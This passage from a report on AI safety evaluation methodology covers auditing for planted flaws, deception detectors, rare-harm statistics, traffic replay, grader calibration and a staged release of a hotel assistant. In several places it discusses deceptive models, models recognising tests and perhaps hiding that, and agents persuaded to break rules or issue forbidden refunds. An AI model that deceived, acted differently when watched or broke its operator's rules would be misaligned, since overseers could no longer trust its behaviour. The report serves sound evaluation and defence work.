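They could also compare planted flaws with natural ones discovered later. A company could keep copies of models that turned out to have serious flaws and give them to auditors who don't know what the flaws are. If method A finds 18 of 20 planted flaws and method B finds 12, but A finds only two of eight natural flaws and B finds five, the planted flaws may have favoured A, though eight cases are too few to be sure. The natural flaws would also be a biased sample, because someone has already noticed each of them. Flaws that remain hidden may be harder to find or may require a different method.

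Testers can run some checks without waiting for a real failure. If a detector is meant to find signs of deception inside a model, they should first check whether another model can identify the deceptive models from their replies alone. If it can, the detector may be picking up the same obvious clues, which a more careful deceiver would not leave. They should also train some models on an equal amount of harmless material, in the same format as the training that made the others deceptive. If the detector flags those models too, it is detecting the training rather than the deception.

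## Choosing further tests and judging the finished argument

Arguments about mechanisms leave some doubts that only more testing can settle, and a developer can rarely test them all. Suppose a hotel chain wants to release an assistant that answers guests' questions, changes bookings and issues refunds. It has two versions of the same model, both trained to refuse harmful requests. Version A learned from example chats, and version B from example agent tasks. A reply counts as harmful if it reveals another guest's details or makes a change that the hotel's rules forbid. Only 50 of the benchmark's 1,000 requests need tools.

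| Requests | Harmful replies, version A | Harmful replies, version B |
|---|---|---|
| 950 without tools | 5 (0.5%) | 14 (1.5%) |
| 50 with tools | 6 (12%) | 1 (2%) |
| All 1,000 | 11 (1.1%) | 15 (1.5%) |

A looks better overall, but the chain expects 40% of real requests to need tools. With that mix, the transport formula gives harm rates of 5.1% for A and 1.7% for B. This reversal depends on only seven harmful replies to requests with tools, so it could be due to chance.

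### Ranking the differences

Testing should start with the differences between benchmark and product that are most likely to change the decision, either by reversing the ranking or by pushing the better method over the limit for release. A leads by only 0.4 percentage points on the benchmark, so the ranking would reverse if a difference worsened A's result by over 0.4 points more than B's. The developer can skip a difference if even its worst plausible effect would leave the decision unchanged. A simple way to prioritize the rest is to divide the chance that each difference changes the decision by the cost of testing it. The table shows how this might look for the hotel.

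| Difference | Chance of changing the decision | Cost of a test | Chance per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More requests need tools | 40% | $4,000 | 10% |
| Conversations are longer | 15% | $3,000 | 5% |
| Some guests look for loopholes | 30% | $10,000 | 3% |
| Guests word requests differently | 2% | $1,000 | 2% |

The chances are guesses, but earlier research can inform them. Gupta and colleagues found that models often made unsafe tool calls for requests they had refused in chat, whereas rewording questions made little difference to leaks in K-Bench's unlearning tests. The stakes matter too, so if guests who found loopholes could do ten times as much damage as ordinary mistakes, testing against those guests would come first.

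The developer should test both methods in each setting. Testing only A with tools might show that tools make A worse, but not that B would be better. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with each of four scaffolds and scored how well each reply helped users check it. The scaffold designed for this purpose raised one model's score to the maximum and had no measurable effect on another's. With 180 transcripts, an average of 15 per combination, the study could detect a large difference like this one but would probably have missed small ones.

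The number of combinations doubles with each yes-or-no difference, so two methods and three differences make 16. A developer who can't test them all should first test both methods in the combination closest to the product, because the choice of which method to release depends on which one leads there. The other combinations help explain a reversal, but estimating how much more a change hurts A than B takes about four times as many tests in total as estimating A's lead in one setting with the same precision.

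### How many tests are enough

After n independent trials with no harmful replies, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With no harmful replies in 300 trials, the bound is 0.99%. A single harmful reply would raise it to about 1.6%, and the developer would then need about 470 trials in total, with no more harmful replies, to bring it below 1%.

Comparing two methods usually takes far more tests. Suppose that the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference between harm rates p₁ and p₂, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. The number of requests for each method is about

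n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Telling a 1% rate from a 2% rate takes about 2,300 requests per method. With only 300 each, the test would miss the difference more than four times in five, so finding "no significant difference" would be very weak evidence that the methods are equally safe.

Large differences take far fewer requests to detect. With tools, the rate is 2% for B and 12% for A, and about 100 requests per method are enough to tell these apart. A developer mainly worried about a large reversal can therefore check for one in several settings with relatively few requests.

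Testing both methods on the same requests also helps. If every request that defeats the better method also defeats the worse one, fewer than 800 requests are enough to distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 2% failure rate. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* that estimating the gap between two models directly can be more efficient than subtracting two separate estimates.

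### Effective sample size

Reweighted results are less precise than the number of tests suggests. Give each case a weight w, its kind's share of deployment divided by that kind's share of the benchmark. The effective sample size is then

(Σ w)² / Σ w²

For the hotel, requests without tools have a weight of 0.6/0.95, or about 0.63, and requests with tools have a weight of 0.4/0.05, or 8. The effective sample size is 1,000² / (950 × 0.63² + 50 × 8²), or about 279. This figure overstates the precision of A's estimate, because A's failures are concentrated in the 50 requests with the largest weight. The estimate of 5.1% is about as precise as one from 140 requests in the product's own mix.

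The most efficient plan for new tests gives each kind of request a share proportional to its share of deployment multiplied by √(p(1 − p)), where p is its failure rate. Based on the benchmark results, 75% of A's new tests should involve tools, but only 44% of B's. An equal split would be a sensible compromise that allows both versions to be tested on the same requests.

A large effective sample size doesn't guarantee that the benchmark covers deployment. If the benchmark had no requests with tools and the developer ignored this difference from deployment, every weight would be 1 and the effective sample size would be the full 1,000. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, had a similar problem when they used one model's logged replies to predict other models' scores. Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size from less than 1% of the sample to over 80%, but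 the estimates still ranked only 47% of pairs correctly, about as often as guessing would. One reason was that the logged model rarely wrote the kinds of replies the other models typically gave.

Prompts from the same template also provide less evidence than independent ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* applies a standard correction, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. If 300 prompts came from 12 templates and ρ was 0.1, they would provide about as much evidence as 88 independent prompts. If none of them produced a harmful reply, the upper bound on the rate of harmful replies would be roughly 3%, instead of the 1% for 300 independent prompts.

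Repeated replies to the same prompt raise a similar problem. For Anthropic's report on Claude 2, testers sampled five replies to each of 328 prompts and counted four prompts that produced a reply more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, but the rate per reply, which is closer to what users experience, can't be calculated from the published figures.

### Evidence about rare harms

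A benchmark result with no harmful replies can be strong evidence about common harms but very little evidence about rare ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* compares the hypothesis that harm occurs at a given rate with the hypothesis that it occurs half as often. The table shows how strongly 520 prompts with no harmful replies would favour the lower rate, and how many such prompts it would take to favour it by ten to one.

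| Higher of the two rates | Odds in favour of the lower rate after 520 clean prompts | Prompts needed for ten to one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14 to 1 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 1.3 to 1 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 1.03 to 1 | 46,049 |

Even a run with one harmful reply would favour the lower rate over a rate of 1% by about seven to one, because at 1% we would expect about five harmful replies. Not every failure therefore proves that a method is unsafe, and some clean benchmark results are informative.

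Skilled red-teaming, in which people or programs actively try to make a model misbehave, can provide the same evidence with fewer prompts. If a red team breaks 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptably safe ones, a failed campaign is nine times as likely with an acceptably safe model as with an unsafe one. At a harm rate of 0.1%, it would take about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts to provide as much evidence. But if the team also breaks 85% of the acceptably safe models, a failed campaign is only 1.5 times as likely with one of them. A red team with a high success rate therefore provides little evidence unless it succeeds much less often against safer models. To estimate these rates, the team has to practise on models with known weaknesses. Each campaign counts as one trial, even if it includes hundreds of prompts, because each attempt builds on the last.

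Testers can also learn more from each prompt. A single reply shows only whether that reply was harmful, but a prompt that usually produces a refusal may still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this chance, p, for each query and use the highest values to predict what will happen with many more queries. They convert p into a score,

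ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and fit a straight line between the ten highest scores and the logarithm of how rare such scores are. If the line holds, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln p for the worst query by the same factor.

For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries has a 0.01% chance of producing a harmful reply, and the worst of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. If p is that chance, −ln p has fallen from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. If it falls by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10,000 will have a chance of about 0.6%, and the worst of 100,000 about 2%. Small chances also add up. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one is 63%.

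When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. That accuracy is good enough to warn a developer of a danger that ordinary tests would miss, but often not good enough to choose between two methods. In one experiment, the researchers forecast which of two models would write the most effective attack for a fixed budget. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the more common answer. When the true chances differed by more than a factor of 100, they were right 79% of the time.

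The forecasts assume that deployment has the same kinds of queries as the test, and that attackers don't adapt. They also rely on only ten scores, which makes them sensitive to chance. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a related method to forecast the chance that at least one new query will exceed a chosen level of risk. If one query in 1,000 exceeds it, there is an 86% chance that at least one of 2,000 new queries will. The paper tests its forecasts by splitting 7,725 queries into 30% for evaluation and 70% to stand in for deployment. The second set is only about 2.3 times as large as the first, so this is a much easier test than predicting a hundredfold increase.

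### Testing on real traffic

Published benchmarks may play only a small part in companies' own safety decisions. For *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks. Those in industry evaluated products with red-teaming, user logs and feedback instead of published benchmarks. Only one developer regularly updated a published benchmark, partly because the others had little incentive to do so. One had put a benchmark online and presented it at a conference but never learned whether other developers used it. The study can't show how common these practices are, because it had only five participants, mostly from the researchers' own networks. But it suggests a reason published benchmarks become outdated while companies' internal tests keep changing.

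Replaying past conversations, as Williams and colleagues did at OpenAI, tests a model on real requests before release and can also compare two safety methods on the same conversations. For kinds of forbidden content whose real rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the replays predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The researchers fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates, but they had updated their method after the model's release.

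Replays may also reduce evaluation awareness. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with almost 100% of tasks from some traditional benchmarks. This is encouraging, although a model may notice more than it reports.

The main assumption is that future conversations will resemble past ones. It can fail if a new tool attracts different users, or if a safety method changes what people ask. The replays also regenerate only one reply, so they can't show how users would respond to it. The researchers excluded temporary chats, which someone planning harm might well prefer, as well as business accounts, conversations with attached files and use through the API.

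Replays can also miss rare behaviour. OpenAI doesn't expect its replays to measure anything that happens in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of a million has only about a 10% chance of including it.

Outside evaluators can use public conversations instead. When OpenAI's researchers replayed 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Forecasts based on public data would often be accurate enough to notice a large increase in misbehaviour, but not to check a strict limit.

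### Checking the grader

Replaying thousands of conversations usually requires an automatic grader, whose mistakes may favour one method. For example, version B might write longer apologies, and the grader might mark those responses as safe even when the model then carries out the request. B would look safer than it is, even though both versions received identical requests.

Landesberg and Narayan propose calibrating the grader on a small sample with more reliable labels, then auditing it on 50 to 200 such labels for each new model or method. The audit checks whether the calibrated scores are too high or too low on average. If they are, the developer should recalibrate the grader for that method or avoid claims about the method's level of harm.

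The test used 4,961 prompts, five model configurations and a cheap grader, and treated GPT-5's scores as the reliable labels. The 95% confidence intervals from the raw grader never contained the correct value. After calibration, about 95% of them did. One configuration, designed to give bad answers, failed the audit because the grader overrated it by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. These results show that a cheap grader can predict a more expensive grader's scores, but not that either grader's scores can predict harm to people.

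An audit of 200 replies is also too small to rule out rare harms. Suppose a grader flags 200 of 10,000 replies and experts confirm that 120 of these are harmful, so the harm rate seems to be 1.2%. If the experts also read 300 randomly chosen replies that the grader had passed and find no harm, up to 1% of the 9,800 passed replies could still be harmful. The true rate could be as high as 2.2%, so the developer couldn't yet claim to meet a 2% limit.

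Zhang and colleagues combine a few reliable labels with many cheap scores in a different way. In the simplest case, with one grader, their estimate is

labelled harm rate − β × (grader's rate on the labelled replies − grader's rate on all replies)

Suppose experts find harm in 6% of a random sample, while the grader flags 10% of the same sample and 14% of all replies. The sample seems to contain fewer harmful replies than the full set, so the estimate should rise. If β is 0.5, it becomes 6 − 0.5 × (10 − 14), or 8%. The grader can be too strict or too lenient without biasing the result, because its errors affect both rates in the same way. In tests on eight benchmarks, the method was 2.7 to 11 times as efficient as the comparison method.

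Zhang and colleagues also derived a deployment-weighted version of this estimate. This version relies on the same assumptions as the transport formula, including overlap. They tested only the estimates for separate kinds of question, so the weighted version's accuracy in a real deployment is still unknown.

### Reading logs and releasing in stages

Reading what an agent did can reveal problems that are not visible in its score. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* examined τ-Bench Airline, which tests customer service agents on simulated customers. Half of its 50 tasks contained errors or ambiguities. Removing them raised the average share of tasks that agents completed correctly in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%.

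The logs also showed differences between agents with similar scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo completed about the same share of tasks, but customers were roughly four times as likely to persuade GPT-4 Turbo to break the airline's rules. For a company that expects pushy customers, this difference is probably a better guide than the scores, although it comes from only 13 tasks.

Testers usually have too many logs to read, so they use AI judges to label them. They need to check the judges' labels against people's labels on logs they didn't use to write the judges' instructions. Logs don't include reasons that a model never wrote down, and a pattern in them doesn't prove what caused a failure. OpenAI found that conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of its rules for model behaviour. Testers can find problems sooner by reading these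 conversations first, but they would overstate the overall rate of violations if they counted only those conversations.

A staged release can test things that replays cannot, such as how guests react to a refusal. The developer should randomly assign each account, rather than each conversation, to a version, because a guest whom one version refuses may try again with the other. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends accounting for such interference when choosing the unit of randomisation, and keeping the model version fixed during a study.

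A staged release is useful only if early users resemble later ones and the developer can notice harm and stop it before it becomes serious. Skilled attackers may ignore a small pilot, and a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. An internal release reduces some of these risks. After several incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks, then wrote tests that reproduced the failures. It found that improving results on these tests led to safer behaviour in later use. This is good evidence for basing tests on real incidents, although such tests may miss failures that haven't happened yet.

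### A reviewer's procedure

A reviewer can check the finished argument in seven steps:

1. *Claim.* State the harm, the product, the users and the limit or comparison.
2. *Differences.* List each mechanism that may differ between the tests and deployment.
3. *Permitting assumptions.* For each difference, state what must be true for the result to carry over.
4. *Evidence.* Record which tests bear on each assumption, and what result would have counted against it.
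5. *Bound.* Calculate how much harm remains possible given the evidence.
6. *Decision.* Approve, restrict or refuse the release. If an assumption lacks support, look for a restriction that makes it unnecessary.
7. *Withdrawal.* Name the observation that would end the approval, and who will look for it.

The developer should set the limit in the first step before seeing the results, because a developer who has already seen a result of 2.2% can easily find a reason why it is close enough to a limit of 2%.

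### Limited approval for the hotel assistant

The hotel claims that, for ordinary guests, version B gives harmful replies to fewer than 2% of requests, and to fewer requests than version A does. To test this, the developer replays 2,000 requests from the hotel's existing chat service through both versions, using simulated booking tools. Half of the requests need tools.

| Requests | Harmful replies, version A | Harmful replies, version B |
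|---|---|---|
| 1,000 without tools | 6 (0.6%) | 12 (1.2%) |
| 1,000 with tools | 90 (9.0%) | 8 (0.8%) |
| Reweighted to 40% with tools | 4.0% | 1.0% |

The gap between 4.0% and 1.0% is far too large to be due to chance, so B is the better choice for this mix. The reviewer then fills in the middle steps of the procedure for B.

| Difference | Permitting assumption | Evidence | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
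| More requests need tools | Future requests of each kind resemble past ones | The replayed requests | Harm in at most 1.4% of replies |
| An AI grader replaces staff | The grader rarely misses harm | Staff read 1,000 replies that it had passed and found no harm | Adds at most 0.3 points |
| Guests respond to refusals | Refused guests don't find another way to cause harm | None, because the replays stop after one reply | Unknown |
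| Some guests attack the assistant | Attacks rarely succeed | Seven of 20 separate red-team campaigns obtained a forbidden refund | Up to 56% of such campaigns could succeed |
| The supplier updates the model | B works equally well after an update | None | Unknown |

The first two rows put harm at no more than 1.7% of replies, below the 2% limit. Each of the two bounds has a 5% chance of being too low, so the total holds with at least 90% confidence, not 95%. The other rows don't support a full release, because the red-team results contradict the assumption about attacks and two other assumptions have no supporting evidence.

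The reviewer therefore grants limited approval. The hotel may give version B to 5% of guests for a month, on a fixed version of the model. Software outside the model will hold any refund above $50 until an employee approves it, allow only one refund per stay, and show the assistant only the records of the guest who is logged in. These limits reduce the damage from an attack even if B fails to stop it. The hotel will also learn from the pilot how guests respond to refusals.

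During the month, staff will check 2,000 randomly chosen requests, and the hotel will withdraw B if 30 or more led to harm. Under this rule, the hotel would withdraw B about 95% of the time if the true rate of harm were 2%, and would withdraw it by mistake about 2% of the time if the rate were 1%. The hotel will also stop at once if a refund above $50 goes through without approval or another guest's record appears in a log, since either event would mean that the outside software had failed. An update to the model will suspend the approval until the developer has repeated the tests.

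A successful pilot would support giving B to more guests under the same limits, but not removing the cap on refunds, because a month without attacks would provide little evidence about what attackers could do.

### Common errors

Many errors leave every published number correct, so a reviewer has to look for missing information. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about frontier models, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* found only one harm measure with exact counts of both failures and trials.

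| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The conclusion is broader than the evidence | The tests cover English chats, but the summary calls the model safe |
| The developer treats the benchmark's average as the product's | The argument never gives the mix of requests in deployment |
| The developer tests only the preferred method in the new setting | The rival has results only on the original benchmark |
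| A small test finds no difference, so the developer calls two methods equal | There is a p-value but no range of plausible differences |
| Related prompts count as independent trials | The report omits the number of templates or separate campaigns |
| Reweighting hides missing cases | The effective sample size is high, but some kinds of request have no tests |
| One check of the grader serves for every method | The report gives a single accuracy figure for the grader |
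| The developer answers doubts about deployment with more benchmark questions | The sample grows, but the setting stays the same |
| The limit changes after the results arrive | No dated plan states the original limit |
| Approval has no end | No observation would lead the developer to withdraw the method |
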